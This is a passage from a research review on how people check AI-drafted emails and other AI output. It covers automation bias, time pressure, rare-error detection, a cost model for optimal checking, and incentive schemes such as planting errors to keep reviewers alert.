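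Atlassian reports only relative changes in flagging, so their practical importance is unclear. If half of the reviewers flagged the missing plan in the rough version, a 22% drop would leave 39%. If only 10% did, it would leave about 8%, and nearly everyone would have missed the flaw either way. The company calls the difference significant. If it means statistically significant, and the groups were about equal in size, at roughly 300 each, then at least a third of reviewers must have flagged the missing plan in the rough version, because a 22% drop from a lower rate would not have been significant.

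According to Atlassian, polish made no meaningful difference to error detection among managers or people aged 46 and over, but detection fell steeply among entry-level employees and people under 30. Atlassian gives no figures for these groups. Managers tend to be older, so the findings on seniority and age may largely reflect the same pattern.

The experiment used only one document, and the account of it comes from the company's own website. The document was a proposal, which is longer than most emails, and its flaws were weaknesses in a plan that reviewers could find without looking anything up. Polish might have less effect on whether reviewers catch a wrong date, since that depends on whether they check it against the email thread. An email program could easily put "Unchecked draft" above everything its assistant writes, but Atlassian's reviewers saw their label only once, and people who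 see the same warning on every draft may soon stop noticing it.

### Where reviewers look

Rojo López, Vicente López and Hvelplund (2024) tracked the eye movements of 25 professional translators and 27 students while they corrected machine translations from English into Spanish. Participants' eyes tended to rest on each spot for less time in neural translations than in older, statistical ones, which suggests that the neural text was easier to take in, but they didn't finish editing it significantly sooner.

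Vardaro and colleagues also tracked the translators' eye movements. The translators looked longer at errors they went on to correct than at correct words in the same positions, and they reread more of the preceding text. When they corrected a mistranslation, they also spent longer on the matching words in the original. But the researchers left uncorrected errors out of this analysis, so the results don't show whether translators skipped those errors or looked at them and accepted them. Knowing which happened would help to separate careless reading from a false sense that the text is right.

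*Identifying Trends In How Readers Evaluate Generative AI Writing*, by Storrusten, Modyanova and McCrory, describes an experiment that could make this comparison for AI text. They tracked the eyes of 15 engineering students who searched for errors in four papers, two written by AI and two by a person. The abstract gives no results. *Eye Movement Features Can Predict Human Preferences on Machine-Generated Texts*, by He, Liu and colleagues, recorded people's eye movements as they read pairs of AI-written passages, but it studied judgements of quality, not whether readers noticed errors. No published study appears to have tracked people's eyes while they reviewed AI-drafted emails.

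### Checking in ordinary AI use

People who judge AI answers may rely more on appearance as the work gets harder. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), evaluators rated answers from several chatbots in three rounds. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on surface features and accepted wrong answers that were well written. The researchers changed both the tasks and the rating forms between rounds, so the denser tasks may not be the only cause.

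Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the AI model Claude, analysed 9,830 chatbot conversations from everyday use during one week in January for its AI Fluency Index. "Fluency" here means skill in using AI, not ease of reading. Another AI model recorded whether users did things such as checking facts or clarifying their goal. In 1,209 of the conversations, Claude produced what Anthropic calls an artifact, such as a document, a piece of code or an app.

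Users making artifacts with Claude were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts than users in other conversations, 5.2 points less likely to identify missing context, and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning. They were also 14.7 points more likely to clarify their goal and 9.7 points more likely to refine the work over several exchanges, so lower effort doesn't explain the difference. In the sample as a whole, users who refined their work were four times as likely to identify missing context as those who didn't, so one would expect people making artifacts to do it more often.

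Anthropic suggests that users may treat work that looks finished as if it were finished, which would fit the Atlassian results. But its analysis shows only a correlation between artifacts and less checking. People choose what to ask for, and those who want an app or a page design may have fewer facts to check than those who ask a question about history. To test whether appearance is the cause, researchers would have to randomly assign people to see the same content as either a finished document or plain text in the chat.

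Anthropic also can't see checks that users make outside the chat. Someone might ask Claude for a delivery email, copy it into their email program, compare it with the thread and correct the date there. The analysis would record no fact-checking. People can test code by running it or show a document to a colleague, but someone who doubts an answer will often say so in the chat. So some of the difference may come from where people check. Even if the finished look caused the whole difference, users would fail to point out missing context in only about one more conversation in twenty.

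## Time pressure, rewards and feedback

People report checking AI output less when they are in a hurry. *Quick Build, Careful Check?* (2026) describes hackathons, short events at which teams race to build software. Some participants preferred to take AI output in small pieces they could review, but under pressure they accepted larger pieces with less scrutiny. These are the participants' own accounts, mostly about code, and they don't measure how many more errors got through.

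Time pressure on someone reviewing email can take three forms. With a deadline, an employee has two minutes to send an email about a delivery before a meeting. With a queue, they have 60 drafts to clear by noon and can divide the time as they like, so looking up a date in one thread leaves less time for the other messages. With fatigue, they have enough time but are on the sixtieth draft and no longer read closely. Nearly all experiments with AI have tested deadlines.

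### Reasoning puzzles with an unreliable AI

The largest set of experiments used puzzles rather than prose. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments (the hypotheses were recorded in advance), in which 1,372 people made 9,593 attempts at puzzles. Everyone got seven puzzles like the one about the bat and the ball, each with a tempting wrong answer. Most participants could consult a chatbot on the same page. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer, with a confident explanation, to others.

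Study 1 took place in a university laboratory with 359 people. The 121 who had no chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. The other 238 solved 71.0% of the puzzles when the chatbot had the right answer and 31.5% when it had the wrong one. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, so both figures include many answers they worked out alone. Access to the chatbot raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong.

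Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. They measure it by how often people who consulted the chatbot gave its wrong answer as their own. Press reports put this share at both 73% and 80%, and both figures are in the paper, but they count different trials. The 80% figure (79.8% before rounding) comes from Study 1 alone. The 73.2% reported in Ars Technica's *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* pools all three studies, including a group in Study 3 that got payment and feedback and followed wrong answers less often. In Study 3, people without payment or feedback rejected 20% of wrong answers, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, which also gives a share of 80%.

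| Group | Followed the chatbot when it was right | Followed the chatbot when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Study 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% |
| Study 2, 30 seconds per puzzle | 67.4% | 72.3% |
| Study 3, no payment or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% |
| Study 3, payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% |

These percentages exclude puzzles on which people never consulted the chatbot. In Study 1, people consulted it on 52.8% of the puzzles for which it had the wrong answer and followed it on 79.8% of those, which is about 42% of all the puzzles it had wrong.

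The percentages also overstate how many mistakes the chatbot caused. Its wrong answers were the ones people often give without help, so someone who had already settled on 10 cents for the ball and then saw the chatbot agree would count as having surrendered. The fall in accuracy is a better guide to the harm. If the chatbot affected only the puzzles on which people consulted it, the share of those answers it turned from right to wrong was roughly

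(45.8 − 31.5) / 0.528 ≈ 27%

The damage is still large, but it is a third of what a reader might infer from the 80% figure. People were more likely to follow the AI's wrong answers if they trusted AI more, and less likely if they scored higher on a short intelligence test.

### A 30-second limit

In Study 2, Shaw and Nave gave 228 people 30 seconds for each puzzle and gave another 257 no time limit. Late answers counted as wrong. Everyone could use the chatbot except on one randomly chosen puzzle, which measured how well they did alone.

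The time limit reduced accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6% on the unaided puzzle and from 51.9% to 38.9% on the puzzles with a chatbot. With the limit, people consulted the chatbot slightly less often and followed its wrong answers about as often (72.3%, compared with 74.6% without the limit). The extra mistakes therefore didn't come from following wrong answers more often.

People under time pressure were much worse at replacing the chatbot's wrong answer with the right one. In an analysis of all three studies, they did so in only 6.2% of cases, about 12 percentage points fewer than without pressure. The share who rejected its answer but still got the puzzle wrong rose by about eight points to 13.8%, and some of them may have run out of time. Similarly, an employee may doubt the date "15 May" but be unable to correct it because they can't open the thread before the meeting.

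By subtraction, the same analysis implies that 80.0% followed the wrong answer under pressure, about four percentage points more than without it. That doesn't match the 72.3% for Study 2, perhaps because the two calculations treat late answers differently. Shaw and Nave also compared cases where people followed the wrong answer with cases where they corrected it, and found that pressure roughly tripled the odds of following, though the 95% confidence interval is very wide (1.03 to 9.88). The results are therefore stronger evidence against a large rise in deference than against a small one.

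The chatbot was also very useful to people in a hurry when it was right. Those who consulted it at least twice solved 71.3% of the puzzles under the time limit when it had the right answer and 12.1% when it had the wrong one. The success rate under the limit was 32.6% on the unaided puzzle.

### Payment and feedback

Study 3 had no time limit. Of its 450 participants, 238 earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for every correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they were right. The other 212 got neither a bonus nor feedback. Payment and feedback together more than doubled how often people rejected wrong answers, from 20.0% to 42.3%.

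People who have just learned that an AI misled them might become suspicious of everything it produces. That would raise the rejection rate for right answers too, but these participants rejected fewer right answers than the others did. If rejecting the chatbot's answer counts as flagging an error, their sensitivity was:

- without payment and feedback, d′ = z(0.200) − z(0.124) ≈ 0.3
- with payment and feedback, d′ = z(0.423) − z(0.078) ≈ 1.2

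These figures are rough because they pool different people and puzzles, but they suggest that participants got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

People who received payment and feedback still followed most of the chatbot's wrong answers. They solved 64.2% of the puzzles unaided but only 45.5% when the chatbot had the wrong answer, a gap of 19 points. Without payment and feedback, the figures were 42.4% and 30.7%, a gap of 12 points. So payment and feedback made people better at the puzzles in general, but didn't reduce the harm from having a wrong answer available.

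Everyone who got payment also got feedback, so nobody can tell from this experiment which of them helped. An employer could reward accurate email, although whether that is worth the money depends on how often drafts are wrong. Immediate feedback would be much harder to provide, because a wrong delivery date may go unnoticed until the customer is waiting for the goods, and a missing cancellation right may never be noticed. If most of the improvement in Study 3 came from feedback, a bonus alone might achieve little.

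Drawing on the study, Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) recommends warnings when an AI is uncertain, prompts to stop and think, and staff training. These ideas are reasonable, but the study's three experiments tested none of them.

### Pathologists with ten seconds

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts did the familiar task of estimating what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumour cells. Two weeks later they assessed the same images again with estimates from a working AI model. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

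The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that direct DNA sequencing requires. In 38 of the 560 AI-supported assessments (about 7%), an expert who had been right without AI switched to a wrong answer after seeing a wrong AI estimate. Nineteen of these cases were among the 280 assessments under the countdown, and 19 were among the 280 without it. In another 29 cases, a correct AI estimate led an expert to change a wrong answer to a right one.

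When experts switched to a wrong answer, their final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. But each average comes from only 19 estimates that varied widely, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The equal number of switches with and without the countdown is also weak evidence that it had no effect on how often people switched, because the data are compatible with a difference of about four percentage points in either direction. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that they may have had too few cases to detect an effect.

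The 7% is a share of all the assessments, including those in which the AI was right or the expert had been wrong from the start, so it isn't a miss rate either. The AI also may not have caused every switch. An expert who estimates the same image twice may give answers on different sides of 25% without any help, and no group did the second round without the AI.

A finer measure did show more deference under pressure. For each assessment, Rosbach and colleagues compared how far the expert had moved from their first estimate with how far their final estimate still was from the AI's:

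reliance = |final − first| / (|final − AI| + |final − first|)

A value of 0 means that the expert ignored the AI, and 1 means that they adopted its estimate. An expert who first says 10%, sees the AI's 20% and settles on 15% scores 0.5, but this is not counted as a switch because both answers are below the 25% line. Average reliance was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a small but statistically significant rise (p = 0.017).

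The puzzles and the pathology experiment suggest that time pressure can make people's answers worse without clearly raising the rate at which they adopt wrong answers from an AI, though it may make them rely on the AI more. Rosbach and colleagues cite one earlier study in which people relied more on automation when short of time and another in which they relied on it less.

### Finding the error against the clock

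In both of these experiments, people knew what to check because each puzzle or image had one answer. A draft email contains many statements, and the reader has to find the one that is wrong. Under a deadline, an employee may send an email with a wrong date, such as "15 May", without considering whether it is right. Time pressure could therefore cause reviewers to miss more errors even if it doesn't make them trust the assistant more.

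The closest test on prose comes from translation. Pavlović and Antunović (2021), in *Towards acquiring post-editing abilities through research-informed practical tasks*, had students correct a 253-word Croatian machine translation of an English medical summary. The researchers analysed the work of 44 students on 41 clear errors, and counted an error as found if the student tried to change it. The students had found 39% of the errors after ten minutes, and 60% after another 12 minutes. Over the whole experiment, about 12% of the edits to these errors failed to improve the text or fixed it only partly.

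The students missed some glaring errors. The translation turned a medical trial into a court trial, and 40% of the students overlooked this in the first ten minutes, whether or not they had the English text. In a sentence about how best to disclose a diagnosis of schizophrenia, the translation had "discover" instead of "disclose". The sentence still read well, and about half of the students missed the error at first.

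| Students who had missed "discover" | With the English text | Without the English text |
|---|---|---|
| After 10 minutes | 48% | 57% |
| After 22 minutes | 19% | 46% |

Extra time was much more useful to students who had something to compare the translation with. Similarly, another minute on the delivery email probably helps only if the employee spends it checking the thread.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of pressure, because every student did the ten-minute phase first and then reread the same text. Students might have found more errors on a second reading even if the first had no deadline. The text also had about one clear error in every six words, far more than a current AI assistant would make. The deadline was also generous by the standards of email, since the same pace would give the employee about a minute and a half for the 38-word delivery email.

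More time may not lead to more checking if people have AI help from the start. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026), 393 people had either 10 or 30 minutes to read seven documents about a polluted town and write an essay on whether to accept the polluter's offer. With 10 minutes, those who could use a chatbot throughout averaged 3.49 points for their arguments and use of sources, compared with 2.75 for those without one. With 30 minutes, those without one tended to do better.

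The extra 20 minutes greatly improved the essays of people who started without the chatbot, but only modestly improved those of people who had it from the beginning. Given 30 minutes, people who had it from the beginning also remembered less of the documents than people without a chatbot. This could matter for draft review, since an employee who lets the assistant read the thread remembers less to compare the draft with. But Zhi and colleagues planted no errors in the chatbot's answers and found no misrepresentations of the documents when they tested the chatbot, so the experiment doesn't measure how well people catch mistakes.

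### Queues and fatigue

No published experiment appears to have varied the deadline, the workload or the number of waiting messages while people reviewed AI-drafted email. The cover-letter writers all had the same time limit. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists are usually short of time because they have many cases, not because a countdown is running, and the same applies to most people with a full inbox. Someone with a queue can study one message and skim the next, which a fixed limit on each item doesn't allow.

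There is even less evidence on fatigue. In *QE4PE* (2025), professional translators who corrected machine translations did not get much faster as they worked through the task. This gives no sign that they began to rush, but speed is a poor measure of how many errors they missed. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a review of 21 studies, found that AI systems that draft clinical notes were generally associated with less mental strain and burnout. Less tired reviewers might check better, but none of the studies directly measured how much effort clinicians put into checking AI output or whether they over-trusted it.

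Researchers could separate the three kinds of pressure by giving people a series of drafts with their email threads and planting the same errors in a random order. They could vary the time limit per message for some participants and the number of waiting messages for others, and compare miss rates early and late in a long session.

In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) showed 50 people pairs of imaginary email scenarios and asked which of the two they would rather have AI draft. The effort of writing the email strongly influenced their choices and urgency had almost no effect, although participants afterwards ranked urgency as their most important reason. If people choose the same way at work, they will review drafts of laborious messages more than urgent ones. Time pressure would then matter less than if they used AI mainly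 for urgent email, but the laborious messages probably contain more to check.

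## How past accuracy and rare errors change checking

People tend to check an assistant's work less as it makes fewer mistakes. Suppose an assistant used to get one delivery date in ten wrong and now gets only one in two hundred wrong. The employee who reviews its drafts catches a smaller share of the wrong dates than before, though she isn't necessarily doing anything wrong.

A reviewer who misses a wrong date may know how rare such errors have become and have decided that looking up every date is no longer worth the time, which is sensible. She may instead believe that the assistant never gets dates wrong, which is over-trust. Or she may know the true error rate and look at every date, but overlook the wrong one because she hardly ever finds one. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of the things they are searching for when those things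 are rare.

These cases could all have the same miss rate but need different remedies. Telling the employee the true error rate would correct over-trust, but would change nothing if she already knew the rate. Researchers could tell the cases apart by asking reviewers how often they think the assistant errs and recording whether they opened the thread before sending a wrong date.

### Rare targets in visual search

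In most laboratory experiments on visual search, the target is present at least half the time. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Wolfe and colleagues were the first visual cognition researchers to study rare targets, and they found that people were far more likely to miss them. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when these appear in 10% of trials or fewer, citing the 2005 experiments by Wolfe and colleagues and two later studies.

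Radiologists and baggage screeners often search for rare targets. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts the number of cancers in North American breast screening at three or four per 1,000 women. Miss rates can be as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, but some of those targets would be hard to see even if they were common.

Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* suggests that people may want more evidence before they call something a target, or may stop searching too soon. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* found that stopping early did not explain the misses in an experiment with moving displays. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues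 (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most of the misses to wandering attention.

Part of the effect may be a sensible response to errors being rare. A reviewer with a sensitivity of 1.6, like the one in the earlier set of 100 drafts, might consider a false alarm as bad as a miss. If half of all drafts are faulty, this reviewer's best threshold is midway between the two curves, which catches 79% of the faulty drafts. If one draft in ten is faulty, the best threshold is ln(9)/1.6 ≈ 1.4 standard deviations higher, and the reviewer catches only 28% of the faulty drafts.

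In email, however, sending an error usually does more harm than a false alarm. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm and one draft in ten is faulty, the best threshold for flagging is back at the midpoint, and a reviewer who catches only 28% of faulty drafts is too reluctant to flag them.

The tendency to miss rare targets is hard to remove. *Individual differences* describes a study by Wolfe and colleagues that tried seven remedies, including having two people search together and slowing people's responses. The only one that helped was adding bursts of trials with common targets and feedback, but it also increased false alarms. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal, but rarity had a stronger effect than reward.

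These experiments used images and physical scenes, and the effect may be larger or smaller in prose. An email, like an X-ray, stays on the screen until the reviewer moves on. But reviewers can't spot a wrong date by its appearance, as they can a knife in a suitcase, and have to open the thread to check it. Researchers could test the effect on email by mixing the same faulty drafts with either a few sound ones or many, and telling reviewers what share of the drafts are faulty.

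### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Two older experiments deal more directly with how an AI system's record affects the people who use it, though both involved judgements rather than prose. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell’Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés each and decide which applicants to interview for a software job. The recruiters were to consider only mathematical ability. The résumés came from real people who had taken a numeracy test, and their scores determined the right answers.

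Some recruiters had no AI. The others saw recommendations from an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or practically always. The instructions stated the AI's accuracy. Recruiters also learned whether they had been right on each of the first 12 résumés, eight of which came with AI recommendations. The main results cover the other 32 résumés, which had no feedback, and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

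| AI accuracy | Followed the AI | Right decisions | Seconds per résumé | Clicks per résumé |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72.3% | 20.2 | 8.1 |
| About 75% | 53% | 75.4% | 30.2 | 8.7 |
| About 85% | 74% | 74.4% | 18.8 | 8.2 |
| Over 99% | 85% | 84.8% | 18.8 | 8.1 |

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 60% longer on each résumé than those with the 85% AI. They were also right slightly more often, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52), as could the difference in clicks. They scored 7.37 against 7.16 on a ten-point measure that also took their confidence into account, a borderline difference (p = 0.06).

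Recruiters spent much longer on each résumé when they knew the AI was often wrong. Those with the 85% accurate AI spent about as long as those with no AI, although Dell'Acqua concludes that people "fall asleep at the wheel" when AI is too good.

The recruiters knew how accurate their AI was, and those with the 85% AI would have done better by following it every time, so the results don't show over-trust either. Collins (2024) notes in *Human-AI collaboration* that their changes reduced its accuracy from 85% to about 74%. The equivalent in draft review would be changing correct dates to wrong ones. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* reports a similar result among hundreds of radiologists. The AI outperformed about three-quarters of them, yet those with access to it did no better on average than those without, and they tended to give its predictions too little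 weight.

Collins also notes that the instructions described the better AI more favorably. They said it had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the weaker one had performed "well" and made "some". This wording could have changed how long people looked, regardless of how they interpreted the percentages. Collins expects the difference in time to reappear if the experiment is repeated, but not the difference in accuracy.

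The 53% figure is also puzzlingly low. A recruiter who ignored the 75%-accurate AI and was right as often as the unaided group would still agree with it about 61% of the time, if their mistakes were unrelated. The shares in the table may therefore be unreliable for calculating how many wrong recommendations people accepted.

### Mammograms after ten correct suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for findings in breast images. Each mammogram had a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

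| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the first ten suggestions were correct, which may have made the radiologists less careful. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes these suggestions as a way to establish the system's credibility. But all 27 radiologists saw them, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of past accuracy. That would have required a second group whose first ten suggestions included errors.

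The researchers also had no comparison with reading without AI, a limitation they acknowledge, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*. Some of the 12 images may have been hard to rate correctly regardless of the suggestions. Also, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, which Sánchez considers far above the error rate of systems in clinical use, so the experiment provides little evidence about rare errors.

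The inexperienced radiologists gave the supposed AI's accuracy a median rating of nine out of ten, although it was right on only 38 of the 50 images. A rating isn't a percentage, but this hints at over-trust. They rated their own skill at a median of two out of ten, so they may also have followed the AI because they didn't trust themselves to do better. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) adds that readers became faster during the session, which could reflect practice or less care.

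Other studies did include readings without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called them unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI, so experience may protect people from AI errors better than the mammogram study suggests.

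Sánchez also describes an experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers looked for cancers that the AI had failed to mark. Their median detection rate for these cancers was 71% without AI and 39% with it. A comparable mistake in reviewing text would be forgetting the cancellation right because the draft doesn't mention it. The experiment shows that AI can make people worse at finding what it missed, but not whether the AI's earlier accuracy is the reason.

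### When checking is worth the time

To tell whether a reviewer checks too little, one needs to know how much checking would be sensible. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works this out by treating a check as a search. The model borrows a formula from a 1946 report that B. O. Koopman wrote for the US Navy. If a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

1 − e^(−V/k)

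where k is the average number of minutes it takes to find an error that is there. With k = 1, a reviewer finds 63% of errors within one minute and 86% within two, so each further minute finds fewer than the one before.

Suppose a share q of all drafts contains an error. An error that the reviewer finds takes R minutes to repair, while one that goes out costs c minutes to sort out later. At the start of a check, each minute finds an error with a probability of about q/k, and each error found saves c − R minutes. Checking therefore pays only if

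q > k / (c − R)

The longer a reviewer looks without finding an error, the less likely it is that one remains. The best time to stop is after k × ln(q / threshold) minutes, when the share of drafts that still contain an unnoticed error has fallen to the threshold.

For emails with k = 1, R = 2 and c = 60, the threshold is 1/58, or 1.7%. If 10% of drafts contain an error, the best check takes ln(0.10 × 58) ≈ 1.76 minutes. It misses 17% of the errors, so 1.7% of emails are sent with an error.

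Suppose the error rate is still 10%, but the reviewer believes it is 1%. Since 1% is below the threshold, they don't check, and 10% of emails go out wrong. They save almost two minutes per email but cause about five more minutes of trouble later. This over-trust makes the reviewer look efficient to anyone who measures only the time spent on drafts.

A reviewer who knows the error rate also misses more errors as the assistant improves:

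| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Errors missed | Emails sent with an error | Total cost per email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.45 min | 9% | 1.7% | 3.9 min |
| 10% | 1.76 min | 17% | 1.7% | 3.0 min |
| 5% | 1.06 min | 34% | 1.7% | 2.2 min |
| 2% | 0.15 min | 86% | 1.7% | 1.2 min |
| 1% | None | 100% | 1.0% | 0.6 min |

A sensible reviewer who weighs the work of checking, the work of repairs and any later trouble still misses 86% of errors when the error rate is 2%. A high miss rate therefore doesn't by itself show that a reviewer trusts the assistant too much. A better assistant saves this reviewer time, but it doesn't reduce the share of wrong emails until its error rate falls below a certain threshold.

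Making errors quicker to find does reduce that share. If placing the thread beside the draft halves k to 30 seconds, the threshold falls to 0.9%. At a 10% error rate, the best check then takes 1.23 minutes instead of 1.76, and 0.9% of emails go out with an error.

We can also use the model to test whether the physicians in Biro's experiment might have been sensibly saving time. They missed two-thirds of the errors when 22% of drafts were faulty. This would be the best policy only if the harm from sending an error, measured in time, exceeded the time needed to repair it by about seven times k, or seven minutes if errors take a minute to find. Seven minutes is far too low a value for the harm to a child with ketoacidosis. But the patients weren't real, so the physicians may have acted as if mistakes did little harm, and they may have expected fewer errors than there were.

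### What a good record proves

A reviewer has to estimate the error rate from experience, and a short run of error-free drafts is weak evidence that the rate is low. After 50 drafts without an error, the reviewer can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below 5.8%. To be equally confident that it is below the 1.7% threshold, they would need about 173 error-free drafts in a row. They would also have to check each one properly, because they learn nothing from a draft they send unchecked unless someone complains.

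Reviewers lose less time by overestimating the error rate than by underestimating it. If the true rate is 10%, a reviewer who believes it is 1% loses three minutes per email compared with the best policy, counting the later trouble from missed errors. A reviewer who expects an error in every draft checks for about four minutes and loses only 1.4 minutes per email.

### Questioning the assumptions

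According to the search formula, people will find any error if they look long enough. The student translators who overlooked the word "discover" provide a rough test. Given how many of those with the English text missed it in the first ten minutes, the formula predicts that 20% would still miss it after 22 minutes, and 19% did. For those without the English text, it predicts 29%, but 46% still missed it. The test covers only one error and a small group of students, but it suggests that the formula works only when people have what they need to recognise the error.

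A short email may also leave nothing more to check once the employee has compared the date, the price and the cancellation right with the thread. With other search curves, Lijo found that the rule for the best checking time no longer held. But a reviewer who over-trusted the assistant still never spent longer checking or let fewer errors through than one who knew the true rate.

Another assumption in the model is that the first seconds of a check are the most productive. In practice, the employee may first have to find and open the thread. If that takes half a minute, the threshold in the email case rises from 1.7% to about 4%, and very short checks are never worthwhile.

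The other assumptions matter to varying degrees:

- **Each draft contains at most one error that matters.** The delivery email had four. Finding the wrong date might make the employee read the rest more carefully, or it might satisfy them that they have done their job.
- **Repairs are sound, and reviewers raise no false alarms.** Earlier evidence shows that editors sometimes make correct text wrong, which reduces the value of checking.
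- **The reviewer decides how long to check and doesn't stop at the first error.** This matters little. If they do stop, 1.6% of emails go out wrong at a 10% error rate instead of 1.7%.
- **The reviewer minimises total time, including the time other people lose.** This is probably the least realistic assumption, because a wrong delivery date often costs the customer more than the person who sent it.

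The model also leaves out the low-prevalence effect. It assumes that a minute of checking finds the same share of errors whether they are common or rare. If people search less effectively for rare errors, k rises as the assistant improves, and more errors get through than the table shows.

Lijo tested part of the model on AI reviewers rather than people. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked short financial briefs against company filings, and its instructions stated the cost of looking up each figure and of letting an error through. In one test, 30% of the briefs contained an error. When Lijo told the AI reviewer this rate, it let no errors through. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it checked about seven fewer of the nine figures, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with an error.

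Every time the AI reviewer looked up a line that exposed the error, it fixed the figure, so the whole difference came from checking less. But it nearly always checked either everything or nothing, while the model predicts partial checks. As Lijo acknowledges, the experiment provides no direct evidence about people. A person may look at a wrong figure and not notice the error, and few email reviewers calculate how much effort a lookup takes.

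### Paying people to look for rare errors

Suppose a wrong email wastes 60 minutes, but the employee expects to lose only ten of them. Their threshold for checking is then 1/(10 − 2), or 12.5%, so at a 10% error rate they don't check, and 10% of emails go out wrong. They behave like the reviewer who over-trusts the assistant, even though they know the error rate. Better information wouldn't help, but an employer could pay them to take more care.

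Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that getting people to check AI output carefully becomes more expensive as AI improves. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes their "human-AI contracting paradox". When errors are rare, careful inspection seldom finds one, so a bonus for good results gives people little reason to inspect. A firm may then prefer to accept occasional failures, delay adopting the better AI, or even choose a less reliable system that keeps people alert.

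Suppose an extra minute of checking finds half of all errors, and an employee wants at least 50 cents for that minute. If 10% of drafts are faulty, the extra minute raises the chance of a correct email by five percentage points, so a bonus paid for each correct email would have to be at least $10 to make the check worthwhile for the employee. If 1% are faulty, the bonus would have to be at least $100.

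In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a general version of this result. If pay rises in a straight line with accuracy, the payment needed to maintain any given level of effort grows at least in proportion to 1 divided by the error rate. More elaborate rules based only on accuracy may slow this growth, but the payment still rises without limit as the error rate approaches zero. The proof assumes that pay for a task can't fall below zero, but an employee who fears losing their job over a wrong price may check carefully without any bonus.

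Yin and colleagues' solution is to plant errors in a small share of tasks and pay a bonus for each one a person corrects. In the invented example, suppose the employer plants an error in 5% of drafts and pays $20 for each one the employee corrects. If a minute of checking per draft finds half of the planted errors, the employee earns an average of 0.05 × 0.5 × $20 = $0.50 for that minute, however rare the assistant's own errors become.

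Planting errors would be harder in email than in the data labelling that Yin and colleagues mainly have in mind, because the email program would have to stop any planted error the employee missed before it reached a customer. Employees might also learn to recognise planted errors and look only for those. The result is a theorem about people who weigh pay against effort, so it doesn't show how office workers would respond. It also doesn't address the low-prevalence effect, although planted errors would make errors less rare and let the employer give feedback. In the puzzle experiments described earlier, payment and feedback together made people reject more wrong answers.

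Cachon also says anything that makes inspection faster or easier will improve results. This may be more practical for email, since few employees earn a bonus for each correct message.

### Whether fewer errors still make email safer

A reviewer who checks less may still send fewer wrong emails if the assistant makes far fewer mistakes. If the share of the assistant's drafts with errors falls below the share of emails that used to go out wrong after review, fewer wrong emails will go out even if nobody checks them.

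This argument is strong when people were already checking poorly. At the rates in Biro's experiment, about 15% of messages go out with an error, so any assistant that errs in fewer than 15% of drafts would do better without any review. The argument is weaker for careful reviewers. The reviewer in the email case sends errors in 1.7% of emails when the assistant errs in 10% of drafts. If the assistant's error rate falls to 4%, this reviewer still has to catch at least 57% of the errors to do as well as before.

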